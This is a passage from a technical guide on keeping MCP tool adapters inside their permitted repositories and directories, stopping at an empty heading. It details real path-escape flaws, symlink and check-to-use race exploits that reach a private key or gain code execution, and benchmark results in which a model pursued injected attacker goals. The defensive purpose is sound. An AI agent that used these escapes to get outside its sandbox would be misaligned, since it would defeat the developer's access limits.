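CVE-2025-68145 is a flaw in `mcp-server-git`, Anthropic's official git adapter. A user could start the server with a `--repository` flag that named one repository, and expect it to stay there. Researchers at the security company Cyata read the source code and found that the function handling tool calls did this instead, as they show in Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*:

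```python
repo_path = Path(arguments["repo_path"])
# ...
repo = git.Repo(repo_path)
```

The model supplied `repo_path`, and the server opened whatever repository it found there without checking the path against the flag. If a developer had set the flag to `/srv/ws/app`, a call with `/srv/ws/payroll` would still have returned the payroll project's history. The server's unrestricted `git_init` tool made this worse, because a caller could turn an ordinary directory into a repository and then read its files.

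Cyata's code contains no boundary check, and a plain absolute path was enough to exploit the flaw. He and colleagues, however, give the root cause as "Incomplete path normalization". Their case study describes an incomplete boundary check and uses a path containing `../` as its example. Someone who followed that label when fixing a similar adapter might add a call that normalises the path and leave the flaw in place. He and colleagues also recommend checking containment after normalising, which is the check the server lacked.

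According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-68145*, the maintainers of mcp-server-git fixed the flaw by adding a function, `validate_repo_path`, and calling it at the start of the tool-call handler. NVD's *CVE-2025-68145 Detail* explains that the new code resolves both the configured repository and the requested path, including symbolic links, and requires the requested path to be within the repository before any git operation runs. NVD lists 2025.12.17 as the first fixed version, but Cyata and OSV's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* list 2025.12.18, so 2025.12.18 is the safer minimum.

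Cyata reported the missing comparison on 24 June 2025, and Anthropic marked it as merely informative the next day. On 6 July, Cyata sent a second report with more damaging flaws in the same server. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July, accepted it on 10 September and committed the fix on 17 December, almost six months after the first report.

Other adapters also declare a limit without enforcing it. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study that searched MCP servers for this kind of flaw, reports 13 findings, two of which became CVEs in Anthropic's git server. Some of the 13 packages define a base directory but don't enforce it at runtime, and two declare a narrow scope but don't validate the path before reading. The researchers prioritized such contradictions when choosing what to report, so the count doesn't show how common they are.

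### The same tool with a host-set root

Even after the fix, the model must still send the path. In Glama's directory of MCP servers, the *git_status* entry lists `repo_path` as the tool's only argument and marks it as required. CERN's *mcp-server-git* lists the same argument for version 2026.1.14. The host already knows the path, so having the model repeat it adds no information, and the adapter must then compare it correctly for every tool. Comparing `repo_path` also didn't cover other arguments. Until version 2026.1.14, file names passed to `git_add` could still point outside the repository (GitLab, *CVE-2026-27735*, 2026).

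A host-set root removes the argument:

```python
REPO = git.Repo(Path(config.repository).resolve(strict=True))  # once, at startup

class GitStatus(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(extra="forbid")                  # closed, no fields

def git_status(arguments: dict) -> str:
    GitStatus.model_validate(arguments)
    return REPO.git.status()
```

The adapter opens the repository once and does not start if the path is wrong. It now rejects any call that contains `repo_path` because the field is unknown, and no text from the model affects which repository it uses.

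native-mcp's *git* documents a server that works this way. The host passes the repository's path on the command line, the server checks it with git at startup, and the status tool takes no arguments. The path may also be a directory inside a repository. Git then works on the whole enclosing repository, which may be more than the developer meant to share. An adapter can prevent this by asking git for the top directory at startup and stopping if it differs from the configured one.

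The drawback is that each repository needs its own running server. A developer with three projects needs three servers, and the model has three nearly identical sets of tools to choose from.

### Handles for several repositories

A handle lets one server cover several repositories without accepting paths from the model. In the Rust package `mcp_git`, whose source code is on docs.rs, the host configures a list of names, each with a path. The model sends a name such as `app`, and the server looks for an exact match in the list and returns an error if there is none. If the model leaves out the name, the server uses the listed repository if there is only one and returns an error if there are several.

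The listing tool in `mcp_git` returns each repository's absolute path along with its name, although the model only needs the name. The server also opens repositories with a function that searches parent directories, so if a configured directory isn't a repository, the server may open a larger one that contains it.

The PyPI page for *git-mcp* describes a similar design. The host sets a parent directory through an environment variable, one tool lists the repositories there, and the other tools take a `repo_name`. The name is a handle only if the adapter looks it up in that list. An adapter that instead joins the name to the parent directory is accepting a free value again, and may let through `../payroll`, which the lookup would reject.

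Handles can also refer to things the adapter creates during a task, such as an open browser. Now that MCP has no sessions, adapters use these handles for anything they need to remember between calls. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, considers this an advantage because it makes the state visible to the model and in audits.

Because a handle is only a name, the adapter still has to check who is sending it. According to the identity-software company Descope, the specification calls for servers to store the state under both the user's ID and the handle, and to take the ID from a verified login token. A stolen handle is then useless to another user. An injected instruction can still cause the agent to misuse a handle in its owner's session, so a handle should allow no more than the task needs.

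### From a name to a stable ID

Sometimes the model has to supply a name, for example when the developer asks for a fix to a library that nobody configured in advance. The adapter should then resolve the name to an identifier that cannot come to refer to a different resource between the check and the operation.

1. Decode once. The JSON parser has already turned escape sequences into characters. The adapter decodes again only if the field's definition requires it, as for a web address, and then only once. In web addresses `%2e` stands for a dot and `%25` for a percent sign, so `%252e` becomes a dot only after two rounds of decoding. A check between the two rounds would not see the dot.
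2. Settle the Unicode form and letter case by the target system's rules. Unicode can represent "é" as a single character or as "e" followed by an accent. The standard form NFC combines the two, and a broader form, NFKC, also replaces variants such as the wide slash used in East Asian text with an ordinary slash. Because this step can produce characters with special meanings, it has to come before the grammar check.
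3. Check the grammar, meaning the characters, length and structure that the target system allows.
4. Resolve the name to a stable ID by asking the system that owns the name.
5. Authorise that ID.
6. Act on the same ID, without looking up the name again.

The rules in the second and third steps differ even among the names in a single call. On GitHub, for instance:

| Name | Letter case | Characters | Stable ID |
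|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Ignored | ASCII letters and digits, a few punctuation marks | Numeric repository ID |
| Account | Ignored | ASCII letters and digits, hardly any punctuation | Numeric account ID |
| Branch | Significant | Most of Unicode, except spaces and some symbols | None for the branch itself, but a commit ID fixes its current contents |

An adapter that lowercases everything would confuse the branches `Release` and `release`, and one that lowercases nothing might refuse a repository that its own list spells differently. The safest way to apply the target's rules is to let the target apply them:

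```python
def resolve_repository(name: str) -> int:
    if not REPOSITORY_NAME.fullmatch(name):
        raise Rejected("Give the repository as owner/name.")
    repo = host_api.find_repository(name)
    if repo is None or repo.id not in PERMITTED_IDS:
        raise Rejected("No permitted repository has this name.")
    return repo.id
```

The repository host's lookup handles letter case here, so the adapter doesn't have to. The function returns the same error for a missing repository and a forbidden one, because different messages would let a caller find out which private repositories exist.

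Branches need slightly different treatment because they move with every commit. `mcp_git` resolves a branch or tag to a commit ID before it reads the history, so a new commit can't change the result halfway through. Its comparison tool also returns both commit IDs, which the model can use in later calls. An adapter that writes to a branch should use the full name, such as `refs/heads/main`, since a tag may also be called `main`. It should also state which commit it expects the branch to point to.

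A list of allowed characters only partly defines which names are valid. One git server in Glama's directory accepts only ASCII letters, digits, full stops, underscores, slashes and hyphens in the names of branches, tags and commits. This pattern rejects valid branch names such as `fix/#42`. Without other checks, it would accept a name that begins with a hyphen, which git may read as an option, and `main..dev`, which git reads as a range of commits.

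### Renamed repositories and look-alike names

Repository hosts usually redirect an old name to the new one after a rename. On GitHub, the redirect lasts until someone creates another repository under the old name. If `acme/app` were renamed and someone else then took that name, an adapter that permits `acme/app` by name would send its pull requests to the other person's repository. An adapter that stored the repository's numeric ID when the developer granted access would keep reaching the original project, or get an error if the project no longer exists.

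The repository's ID also stays the same after a transfer to another owner, so a cautious adapter checks the owner's account ID as well to detect a change in who controls the repository. Account names, like repository names, can be reused. A request for a review from `jsmith` may reach a stranger if the original user has given up the name.

Look-alike characters mainly deceive people. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" look identical in most fonts, but they are different characters that neither NFC nor NFKC merges. An adapter that compares IDs will distinguish two repositories that the developer approving the call may mistake for one. A grammar limited to ASCII prevents this for repository and account names. Git allows Cyrillic letters in branch names, so an approval screen should mark unexpected characters or show their codes. ASCII also has look-alikes, such as "rn" and "m", so it helps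 to tell the developer when the agent has never used a repository before.

### Names inside API addresses

Many adapters build the address of an API request from a template such as `/repos/{owner}/{repo}/pulls`. If the adapter inserts the values unchanged, a value can change the structure of the address. A slash adds a level to the path, a question mark ends the path, and a hash sign makes the client drop everything after it. The adapter may approve what looks like a repository name and then use its own token to call a different part of the API.

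Percent-encoding each value as a single path segment handles these characters, but common defaults don't encode values this way. Python's `urllib.parse.quote` leaves slashes alone unless the programmer passes `safe=""`. It also leaves dots alone, and many HTTP clients remove `..` and the segment before it before sending the request, so a repository named `..` would turn `/repos/acme/../pulls` into `/repos/pulls`. The grammar therefore has to exclude `.` and `..` as complete names.

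Some branch names, such as `fix/dates`, legitimately contain slashes. The adapter should encode this one as `fix%2Fdates`, and the encoding should be tested against the real service because some proxies decode the slash too early. A numeric ID avoids the problem. If the API accepts only names, the adapter should use the name that the host returned with the ID, not the one the model sent. This leaves a small check-to-use race, because the repository could be renamed between the two requests.

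### When normalisation merges different requests

Normalisation can remove a difference that matters. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system that checks a coding agent's actions against a policy and keeps a signed record of each decision. Separate adapters for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex translate requests into a common form. The system hashes this form so that an auditor can later confirm which action the policy allowed or refused.

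The Codex adapter converted a command's argument list to text by joining the items with spaces. Zhou gave it two lists for `printf`, a program that prints its arguments:

| Argument list | Joined text | Output when run directly |
|---|---|---|
| `["/usr/bin/printf", "%s", "a b"]` | `/usr/bin/printf %s a b` | `a b` |
| `["/usr/bin/printf", "%s", "a", "b"]` | `/usr/bin/printf %s a b` | `ab` |

The two commands do different things, but normalisation turned them into the same action. The hash function worked correctly and gave both the same hash. An auditor with the signed record could not tell which command the agent had requested. Zhou used synthetic inputs, and did not show that the current version of Codex can send such lists or that an attacker could exploit the lost difference.

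Zhou also compared the two adapters on nine kinds of synthetic request, and their results differed for three. Joining the items helped when a destructive command arrived as a list, because the Codex adapter turned it into text that a policy rule recognised and blocked. The Claude Code adapter kept the list, which the same rule did not match because it matched only text. Claude Code sends its shell commands as text in practice, so Zhou regards this gap as latent. A write to a forbidden directory was blocked with the Claude Code adapter but allowed with the Codex adapter, because Claude Code's request has a separate path field and Codex's has the path inside a patch. The third difference was a request labelled with the wrong event name, which only the Codex adapter rejected. Both of the harmful requests got through because the policy allowed by default whatever no rule matched.

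These failures correspond to two requirements for a canonical form. Here, *c(x)* is the canonical form of a request *x*, and *r(x)* is what the target system does when it receives *x*.

- No merging: if *c(x)* = *c(y)*, then *r(x)* = *r(y)*. The `printf` commands break this rule.
- No leftover aliases: if *r(x)* = *r(y)*, then *c(x)* = *c(y)*. The destructive command breaks this rule, since its list and text versions had different forms.

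The policy determines which violation is dangerous. If it lists permitted requests, merging distinct requests lets a forbidden one pass as permitted, while a leftover alias only causes an unnecessary refusal. If it lists forbidden requests, a leftover alias lets a forbidden request through under another spelling. Normalising too little is therefore safer than normalising too much when an adapter uses a list of permitted requests.

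The adapter can limit the harm from merging by running the canonical form *c(x)* and discarding *x*, so that a merged request can at worst perform the operation the policy approved. CATP can't do this because it only advises the agent program, which then runs the original request. A better canonical form for a command is the list itself, written as a JSON array, because this preserves the boundaries between items.

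`mcp_git` has a milder case of merging. To read a file from an earlier commit, it joins the revision and the path with a colon. Revision `main` with path `docs:plan.md` and revision `main:docs` with path `plan.md` both become `main:docs:plan.md`. Both requests stay within the same repository, so the merging does little harm. Forbidding colons in the revision would keep the requests distinct.

### A benchmark for conflicting hints

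A request can also identify the resource in two conflicting ways, such as a handle for one note and a separate field that names another. If the adapter checks permission for one note but reads the other, the check doesn't cover the note it reads. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) is a benchmark that tests for this. It defines eight security rules for MCP-style agent runtimes, one of which requires the adapter to determine which resource its code will access, whatever hint the caller provides.

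The main test consisted of 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows. A script sent every request, so the results don't depend on whether an attack would mislead a model. With no checks on execution, all 18 attacks succeeded. With common connection-level measures, such as scanning tool descriptions, checking ownership and asking for approval, 11 still succeeded, and one legitimate workflow failed because the ownership check didn't recognise delegated access. Liu also tested two systems that enforce all eight rules, Liu's own handle-based runtime (HCP) and a separately written access-control list (ACL). Both stopped every attack and completed every workflow.

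To find out what each check contributes, Liu made 16 copies of HCP with one check removed from each and ran the whole test again. Removing the comparison between requests and permissions let six attacks succeed. Removing the check on a handle's owner let two succeed, and removing the check on its expiry let one succeed.

When Liu changed HCP to trust the caller's hint, all 18 attacks in the main tests still failed and all 25 workflows still passed. Only a separate test, in which an otherwise authorised read carried a conflicting hint, exposed the unauthorised access. This is probably the benchmark's most useful result for adapter authors, because an ordinary test suite could miss the same mistake. Every test of `mcp-server-git` that passed the configured repository as `repo_path` would have succeeded despite CVE-2025-68145. To detect that flaw, a test has to configure one repository and request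 another.

The evidence for this rule is one targeted case, and Liu wrote the attacks, the checks and both of the systems that passed. The benchmark also depends on the adapter accurately reporting which resource it will access. It therefore shows how the flaw arises and how to detect it, but not how often real adapters have it.

Liu also ran language models on 24 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging environments with planted attacks. Without restrictions, a DeepSeek model achieved four of the attacker's goals. Under the two controlled systems, the controls blocked all ten calls it made towards such goals. An OpenAI model never attempted an attacker's goal, and neither did three other models in a follow-up, so those runs did not test the blocking. In tests with real MCP servers, both systems stopped a write to a file that the agent had no permission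 to change, but they did not stop the agent from sending a secret to a destination it was allowed to use.

### Normalising or refusing

An adapter that receives `Acme/App` when its list contains `acme/app` can convert the name or refuse it. To refuse it, the adapter computes the canonical form and returns an error if the received name differs. The error can include the correct spelling if the caller has access to the resource.

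Refusing non-canonical spellings is usually better for names that the model copies from the adapter's own output. The model already has the canonical spelling, so a different one suggests a guess or interference. Refusing also ensures that the approval screen, check, operation and log contain the same text, which makes an incident easier to trace. However, it requires an extra exchange whenever the model gets a name slightly wrong.

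Liu's data suggests that strict matching may rarely deny writes that are equivalent to permitted ones. Across the AgentDojo runs, the two controlled systems denied 241 writes that did not match the permitted ones. Liu replayed these with looser rules that accepted equivalent date formats and city names and ignored letter case and surrounding spaces in identity fields. None of the 241 decisions changed. Of the denied writes, 219 differed in substance from every permitted write with the same tool, and only one was equivalent. A separate probe showed that ignoring letter case could treat two different recipients as the same. Liu chose the looser rules after looking at the data, so the result is exploratory.

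Strict permissions did lower the success rate in those runs. On the follow-up's tasks without attacks, the models succeeded in 68 of 69 attempts with no restrictions, 60 of 68 under the ACL and 59 of 67 under HCP. Spelling doesn't seem to explain the difference. Liu had derived the permissions from one reference solution for each task, and the models sometimes chose a different solution.

Converting makes more sense for names that people type, provided the target system treats the spellings as equal. A developer who writes `Acme/App` in a request shouldn't get an error about capital letters. The adapter can pass the name to the repository host and check the ID in the reply against its list.

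## Keeping file access inside the workspace

File paths are usually free values, so `read_file` needs a containment check, which tests whether the file the operating system will open is inside `/srv/ws/app`. The text of the path isn't enough to tell, because the operating system follows a path one component at a time. It moves up a directory at each `..`, and when it meets a symbolic link, a small file that holds another path, it continues from wherever the link points.

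An attacker can get a malicious symbolic link into a workspace without access to the developer's computer. Git stores symbolic links, so an outside contributor can add one in a pull request. Archives can contain them too.

### Comparing paths

Here are three versions of the check in Python, from the weakest to the strongest:

```python
ROOT = "/srv/ws/app"

def string_prefix(path):
    full = os.path.normpath(os.path.join(ROOT, path))
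    return full.startswith(ROOT)

def prefix_with_separator(path):
    full = os.path.normpath(os.path.join(ROOT, path))
    return full == ROOT or full.startswith(ROOT + "/")

def resolve_then_compare(path):
    full = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(ROOT, path))
    root = os.path.realpath(ROOT)
    return full == root or full.startswith(root + "/")
```

`string_prefix` joins the path to the root, resolves any `..`, and checks whether the result begins with the root. Without resolving `..`, it would accept `/srv/ws/app/../payroll/staff.csv`, which begins with the root `/srv/ws/app` but lies outside it. It still wrongly accepts `../app-archive/plan.md`, which resolves to `/srv/ws/app-archive/plan.md`. That path is outside the workspace but also begins with `/srv/ws/app`.

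`prefix_with_separator` requires a slash after the root, which excludes the sibling directory, but it still examines only the text of the path. If `docs/notes.md` is a link to the developer's private SSH key, the path passes the check and the operating system opens the key. Two MCP file servers had this flaw, disclosed in January 2026. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67366* (2026), `filesystem-mcp` checked the path before resolving links and then called a read function that follows them. `fast-filesystem-mcp` relied on Node.js's `path.resolve()`, which normalizes the text of a path but doesn't resolve links, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-67364* (2026).

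Normalising a path can also change which file it refers to. For example, `normpath` shortens `build/../plan.md` to `plan.md`. But if `build` is a symbolic link to `/srv/shared/out`, the operating system follows the link before applying `..`, so the original path opens `/srv/shared/plan.md`. An adapter that checks the normalised path must therefore open that path, never the original string.

`resolve_then_compare` calls `realpath`, which follows every link and returns a path that contains none. The root must be resolved too. On macOS, for example, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so a resolved file would never appear to be inside an unresolved `/tmp/app`. New files are harder to check because their paths don't exist yet. Python's `realpath` resolves as much of a missing path as it can, but the Node.js equivalent raises an error that the programmer has to decide how to handle.

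The table compares these checks with a stronger method, in which the operating system enforces the boundary while it opens the file. In the example, `docs/notes.md` is the link to the private key, `build` is a link to a directory outside the workspace, and the host also offers a `write_file` tool that can create files.

| Path | String prefix | Prefix with separator | Resolve, then compare | Open relative to a directory handle |
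|---|---|---|---|---|
| `src/dates.py`, an ordinary file | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| `../app-archive/plan.md`, in a sibling with a shared prefix | Allows, wrongly | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| `../payroll/staff.csv`, a parent traversal | Refuses, but only because it normalises first | Refuses, but only because it normalises first | Refuses | Refuses |
| `docs/notes.md`, a link to an outside file | Allows, wrongly | Allows, wrongly | Refuses | Refuses |
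| `build/report.txt`, a new file under a linked directory | Allows, wrongly | Allows, wrongly | Depends on how the code treats missing files | Refuses |

### A sibling directory in Anthropic's filesystem server

Anthropic's filesystem server, written for Node.js, is the reference MCP adapter for files. A user starts it with a list of allowed directories. *EscapeRoute* describes two ways to get around that list. Beber found both while working for the security company Cymulate and reported them on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May and released a patch on 1 July.

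CVE-2025-53110 came from checking paths by string prefix. The server normalised the requested path and then used `startsWith` to compare it with each allowed directory. A user who allowed `/private/tmp/allow_dir` therefore also let the agent list, read and write files in `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`. The flaw only exposed files and directories whose paths began with an allowed directory's path, but such names are common. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* gives the example of `/mnt/finance/data` and `/mnt/finance/data-archived`. Its author found the flaw independently and reported it on 1 June 2025, when Anthropic was already tracking it.

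Beber gives the flaw a severity score of 7.3, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) gives it 9.6 (Critical) under version 3.1 of the scoring system. The lower score seems more reasonable for a flaw that depends on the names of neighbouring directories.

The same mistake can remain in a project that already has a correct check. Vulcan File Ops' *Snyk Vulnerability Audit Report* (2025), the project's audit of its own MCP file server, describes a `make_directory` tool that used its own plain prefix comparison. The project fixed the tool by having it call the shared function, which requires the separator. A self-audit is weak evidence that the rest of the server is sound, but this example is a good reason to use one shared containment function for every tool.

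### A refusal that became permission

The server did have a check for links. CVE-2025-53109 arose because that check raised its refusal inside a block whose error handler had another purpose. In condensed form, the code worked like this:

```typescript
try {
  const real = await fs.realpath(path);
  if (!allowed(real)) throw new Error("link leads outside");
  return real;
} catch {                        // for files that do not exist yet
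  const parent = await fs.realpath(dirname(path));
  if (!allowed(parent)) throw new Error("parent is outside");
  return path;                   // the link, not its target
}
```

Suppose an allowed directory contains a link named `test` that points to `/etc/sudoers`, the file that controls administrator rights:

1. `realpath` follows the link and returns `/etc/sudoers`.
2. The comparison correctly finds that this is outside and throws an error.
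3. The `catch` block receives the error. Its author expected only one kind, the error that `realpath` raises for a missing file.
4. The block checks the directory that contains the link. That directory is allowed.
5. The function returns the path of the link, and the read or write that comes next follows it to `/etc/sudoers`.

The link had to be the last component of the path. If a linked directory came earlier, the server followed that link when it resolved the parent, and refused the request.

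Beber combined the two flaws by creating a sibling directory with the shared prefix and putting the link there, though a link inside the allowed directory also works. He then got code execution by writing through a link to the macOS launch agents directory, where a file can start a program when the user next logs in. In Beber's test, after the server had granted the access, Claude compared the directory it had used with the server's list of allowed directories and remarked that the difference might be a security vulnerability.

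Error handling in a containment check should end in refusal unless the error is exactly the one that the author expected. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default, applied to exceptions. The repair is to keep the comparison out of the `try` block and to let only one error code through:

```typescript
let real: string | null = null;
try {
  real = await fs.realpath(path);
} catch (error) {
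  if (error.code !== "ENOENT") throw error;   // ENOENT: no such file
}
if (real === null) return checkNewFile(path);
if (!allowed(real)) throw new Error("outside the workspace");
return real;
```

`checkNewFile` can still allow a write outside the workspace, because `realpath` also reports a missing file when a link exists but its target doesn't. If a link points to a launch agent that doesn't exist yet, the link looks like an ordinary new file, its parent directory passes the check, and the write creates the launch agent outside the workspace. The adapter has to check whether the last component of the path is a link, or create the file in a way that refuses links.

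The advisories give different fixed versions. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives 0.6.4 or 2025.7.01, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists versions before 0.6.3 and 2025.7.1 as affected and advises upgrading to 2025.7.1. Versions 2025.7.1 and later contain the fix according to both.

### The check-to-use race

An adapter that resolves links before comparing paths still looks up the path twice, once to check it and once to open it. The file system can change between the two lookups, and careful error handling can't remove this weakness.

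Suppose the agent runs the project's tests in a container that can write to the workspace and can't read the developer's home directory, but `read_file` runs outside the container under the developer's full account. One of the tests comes from a malicious contributor.

| Moment | `read_file` adapter | Malicious test | `docs/notes.md` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resolves the path and finds no link | Waits | Ordinary file |
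| 2 | Confirms that the result is in the workspace | Waits | Ordinary file |
| 3 | Prepares to open the file | Replaces the file with a link to the developer's private key | Link |
| 4 | Opens the approved path, which now leads to the key | Waits | Link |
| 5 | Returns the key to the model | Puts the ordinary file back | Ordinary file |

The link does not have to work inside the container, because the adapter follows it from outside. The test can also keep swapping the file until one of the agent's reads falls at the right moment. Checking again just before opening the file shortens the gap between the check and the opening, but doesn't eliminate it. The attacker can also replace a directory in the path instead of the file itself.

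How much the race matters depends on who else can write to the workspace. If the malicious test ran under the developer's account without a container, it could read the key directly and would gain little from the race. In *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, Neil (2025) accepts that validating the path can be enough when no attacker has access to the local file system. He adds that an attacker can still get such access on a single-user machine, for example through a container or an archive that unpacks a link and then a file beneath it. The race deserves attention in coding agents because they often run project code in a container and their adapters outside it.

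Some reports of races describe a simpler flaw. Viridis Security's *Security Report* (2026) describes an attack on an MCP file server in which the attacker replaces an approved file with a link after the check. But according to the report, the server checks only the text of the path, so a link that was already there would also pass and the attacker doesn't need to win a race. Moving the check closer to the open call would not fix that server.

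### Letting the operating system enforce the boundary

The remedy is to check the path and open the file in one operation. The adapter opens the workspace once at startup and keeps a directory handle, which is the operating system's reference to an open directory. This is unrelated to the handles that an adapter issues to a model. The adapter then has the operating system open each file relative to that directory and refuse any path that leaves it. Once a file is open, later changes to the path don't affect which file the adapter reads.

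Unix systems have long had a call for opening a file relative to a directory, `openat`, but it does not enforce a boundary. A Go proposal notes that `openat` still accepts absolute paths, `..` and links that lead outside. Linux added the missing restriction in version 5.6 with `openat2`:

```c
struct open_how how = {
    .flags = O_RDONLY | O_NONBLOCK | O_CLOEXEC,
    .resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS,
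};
int fd = syscall(SYS_openat2, workspace_fd, path, &how, sizeof how);
```

According to the Linux man page *openat2(2)*, `RESOLVE_BENEATH` makes the call fail with the error `EXDEV` if any component of the lookup is outside the given directory. It rejects all absolute paths and absolute links, even a link that points back into the workspace. Relative links that stay inside still work.

A different error, `EAGAIN`, means the kernel could not rule out an escape through `..` while something else was changing the directories. Neil describes a race in which an attacker moves a directory up a level while the operating system is partway through a path that contains `..`, so the remaining steps climb too far. The adapter may retry after `EAGAIN`, but it should give up after a few attempts. Older kernels lack `openat2`, and an adapter that falls back to an ordinary `open` on them would repeat the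 mistake of CVE-2025-53109.

Two other options are easy to confuse with this one. `O_NOFOLLOW`, an older flag, refuses a symbolic link only if it is the last component of the path. `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` treats the workspace as the root of the file system, so a request for `/etc/passwd` resolves to `/srv/ws/app/etc/passwd`. Container software needs that behaviour, but for an adapter, refusing the request is usually better than silently opening a different file from the one the model named.

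FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent flag, `O_RESOLVE_BENEATH`. According to the Linux man-pages, it replaced an earlier flag, `O_BENEATH`, which a bug had made effectively insecure.

### Go's os.Root and comparable libraries

Few adapter authors want to make system calls by hand. Go 1.24 introduced `os.Root`, a type that represents one directory and offers the usual file operations inside it:

```go
workspace, err := os.OpenRoot("/srv/ws/app")   // once, at startup
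file, err := workspace.Open(path)              // for every call
```

Neil suggests a rule of thumb that any program joining a fixed directory to a file name from outside should probably use `os.Root` instead. The type works on both Unix and Windows. If someone moves the workspace on Unix, the adapter keeps using the same directory in its new location, while on Windows the open handle prevents the move.

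Before Go 1.24, Neil recommended packages such as Google's `safeopen`. Another Go library, *filepath-securejoin*, has an `OpenInRoot` function that uses `openat2` on kernels that support it.

File access is harder to secure in Node.js because its standard file interface lacks the `openat` family. Neil notes that even `os.Root` is vulnerable to check-to-use races when Go code runs on top of Node.js. Any adapter that uses only the standard interface, including Anthropic's filesystem server, is presumably vulnerable too. The adapter's author could move file access into a small helper program written in Go or C. Without such a helper, resolving and comparing paths is still worth doing, but only a sandbox around the adapter will contain a successful race.

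Both mechanisms have limits, which their documentation mostly states:

| Found inside the workspace | `openat2` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Go's `os.Root` |
|---|---|---|
| Another file system or directory mounted there | Enters it, unless the caller adds `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | Enters it |
| Magic links, the link-like objects in Linux's `/proc` | Refuses for now; `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` guarantees it | Does not promise to block special files in `/proc` |
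| Device files | Opens them | Opens them on Unix; refuses reserved device names on Windows |
| A hard link to an outside file | Opens it | Opens it |

`os.Root` deliberately lets paths cross mounts. Neil reasons that an ordinary user can create symbolic links but needs administrator rights to mount a directory. That seems right for an attacker, but an honest administrator may have mounted a directory of secrets into the workspace. `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` blocks paths that cross mounts, but this may cause errors on systems that use mounts for ordinary project files.

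A hard link is a second name for a file, equivalent to the first. It has no target path to resolve, so every check in this section allows it. Git doesn't store hard links, so a pull request can't deliver one, but a tar archive can. After opening a file, the adapter can check how many names it has and refuse it if there are several. This breaks some legitimate projects, because package managers such as pnpm use hard links to save disk space. The adapter should always refuse anything other than a regular file, because reading from a device or a named pipe may never end. The `O_NONBLOCK` flag in the code above keeps the open call itself from waiting on a pipe.

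These measures protect only the operations the adapter performs through the directory handle. If the adapter passes a path to another program, such as git, that program looks the path up again by its own rules.

### Escapes from os.Root in 2026

`os.Root` itself has had flaws. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (7 July 2026) describes an escape on Unix systems that needed only a trailing slash, not a race condition (CVE-2026-39822). `os.Root` refused to open `link` if it was a symbolic link to an outside location, but it opened `link/`. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-39822* traces this to `O_NOFOLLOW`, which did not stop the operating system from following the link when a slash came after it. The flaw is fixed in Go 1.25.12, 1.26.5 and the second release candidate of 1.27.

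Exploiting a flaw in `Root.Chmod`, which changes a file's permissions, did require a race. The method checked that its target was not a link to a file outside the root, then passed Linux a flag to prevent it from following links. OSV's *GO-2026-4864* (2026) explains that the Linux call silently ignored the flag, so an attacker who swapped in a link after the check could change the permissions of an outside file. By contrast, `openat2` returns an error for any unknown flag, just as a closed schema rejects unknown fields.

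The description of a Go code change, *os*, gives the steps of a third escape, CVE-2026-27139. A program opens a directory in the root and lists it. An attacker then replaces the directory with a link to `/etc`. When the program asks for details of one of the listed files, Go looks the name up again and returns the size and modification time of the matching file in `/etc`. The flaw exposed the existence and metadata of files outside the root, but not their contents.

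These flaws are a weak reason to write the check by hand, because they come from details of Unix that an adapter's author is unlikely to know, and the Go team fixes them in one place. Go compiles its standard library into each program, so an adapter gets the fix only when someone rebuilds it with the patched release. The flaws do show that the adapter's own tests should include a link with a trailing slash.

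### Recursive searches

A tool that searches a directory tree accesses every file it finds, so it must check that each one is inside the permitted directory. In September, Eve (2026) reported in *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server* that the server's search tool checked only the directory where the search began. Eve built the server and tried its read and search tools on a file outside the permitted directory that was reachable through a link. The read tool refused the file with an error about links, but the search tool returned the file's text.

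The search function checked the type of each directory entry with a call that follows links, so it treated a linked directory like any other and searched inside it. Eve had notified the maintainer the day before publishing but had received no reply, and withheld the full reproduction for 90 days. According to the same report, Anthropic's filesystem server resolves and checks every entry as it goes. Simpler tools can skip links during a search, but they will miss some files in projects that use them.

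### New files and deletion

For a new file, an adapter without a directory handle can resolve the parent directory, check that it is inside the workspace root, and add the file name. The Rust library *heartbit-core* does this and has the caller write to the resulting path instead of the original one. A file server listed by Glama searches up the path for the deepest existing directory, so it can also check a path with several missing directories.

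The last component of the path may still be a link to a missing target. On Unix, opening the file with both `O_CREAT` and `O_EXCL` makes the call fail if anything already has that name, including such a link. DeSimone (1996) corrected a common misreading of these flags in *Re*, a message on the Bugtraq security mailing list: they protect only the last component, so an attacker can still swap a directory further up. The Windows counterpart is `CREATE_NEW`, which SEI's *FIO03-C. Do not make assumptions about fopen() and file creation* demonstrates.

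To overwrite an existing file, Vulcan File Ops writes the new contents to a randomly named temporary file in the same directory, then renames it over the old one. If the old name is a symbolic link, renaming replaces the link instead of following it. Renaming also protects a file outside the workspace that has a hard link inside it, because the workspace name now refers to the new file and the outside file is unchanged. The adapter may have to copy the old file's permissions to the new one, since otherwise a script could stop being executable.

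To delete a path, the adapter should resolve only the parent directory and delete the last name there. If that name is a link, this removes the link and leaves its target alone, which is normally what the user wants. Resolving the whole path first would delete the target and leave a broken link. A recursive deletion must never enter a linked directory, and the adapter should refuse to delete the workspace root, for example when the path is `.`. Go's `os.Root` now has methods for deleting and renaming files and for creating links. According to its documentation (Go, 2024), the `Symlink` method does not check where the new link points, so an adapter that offers it lets the model create a link that leads outside the workspace and that other programs will follow.

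### Case-insensitive disks and Windows paths

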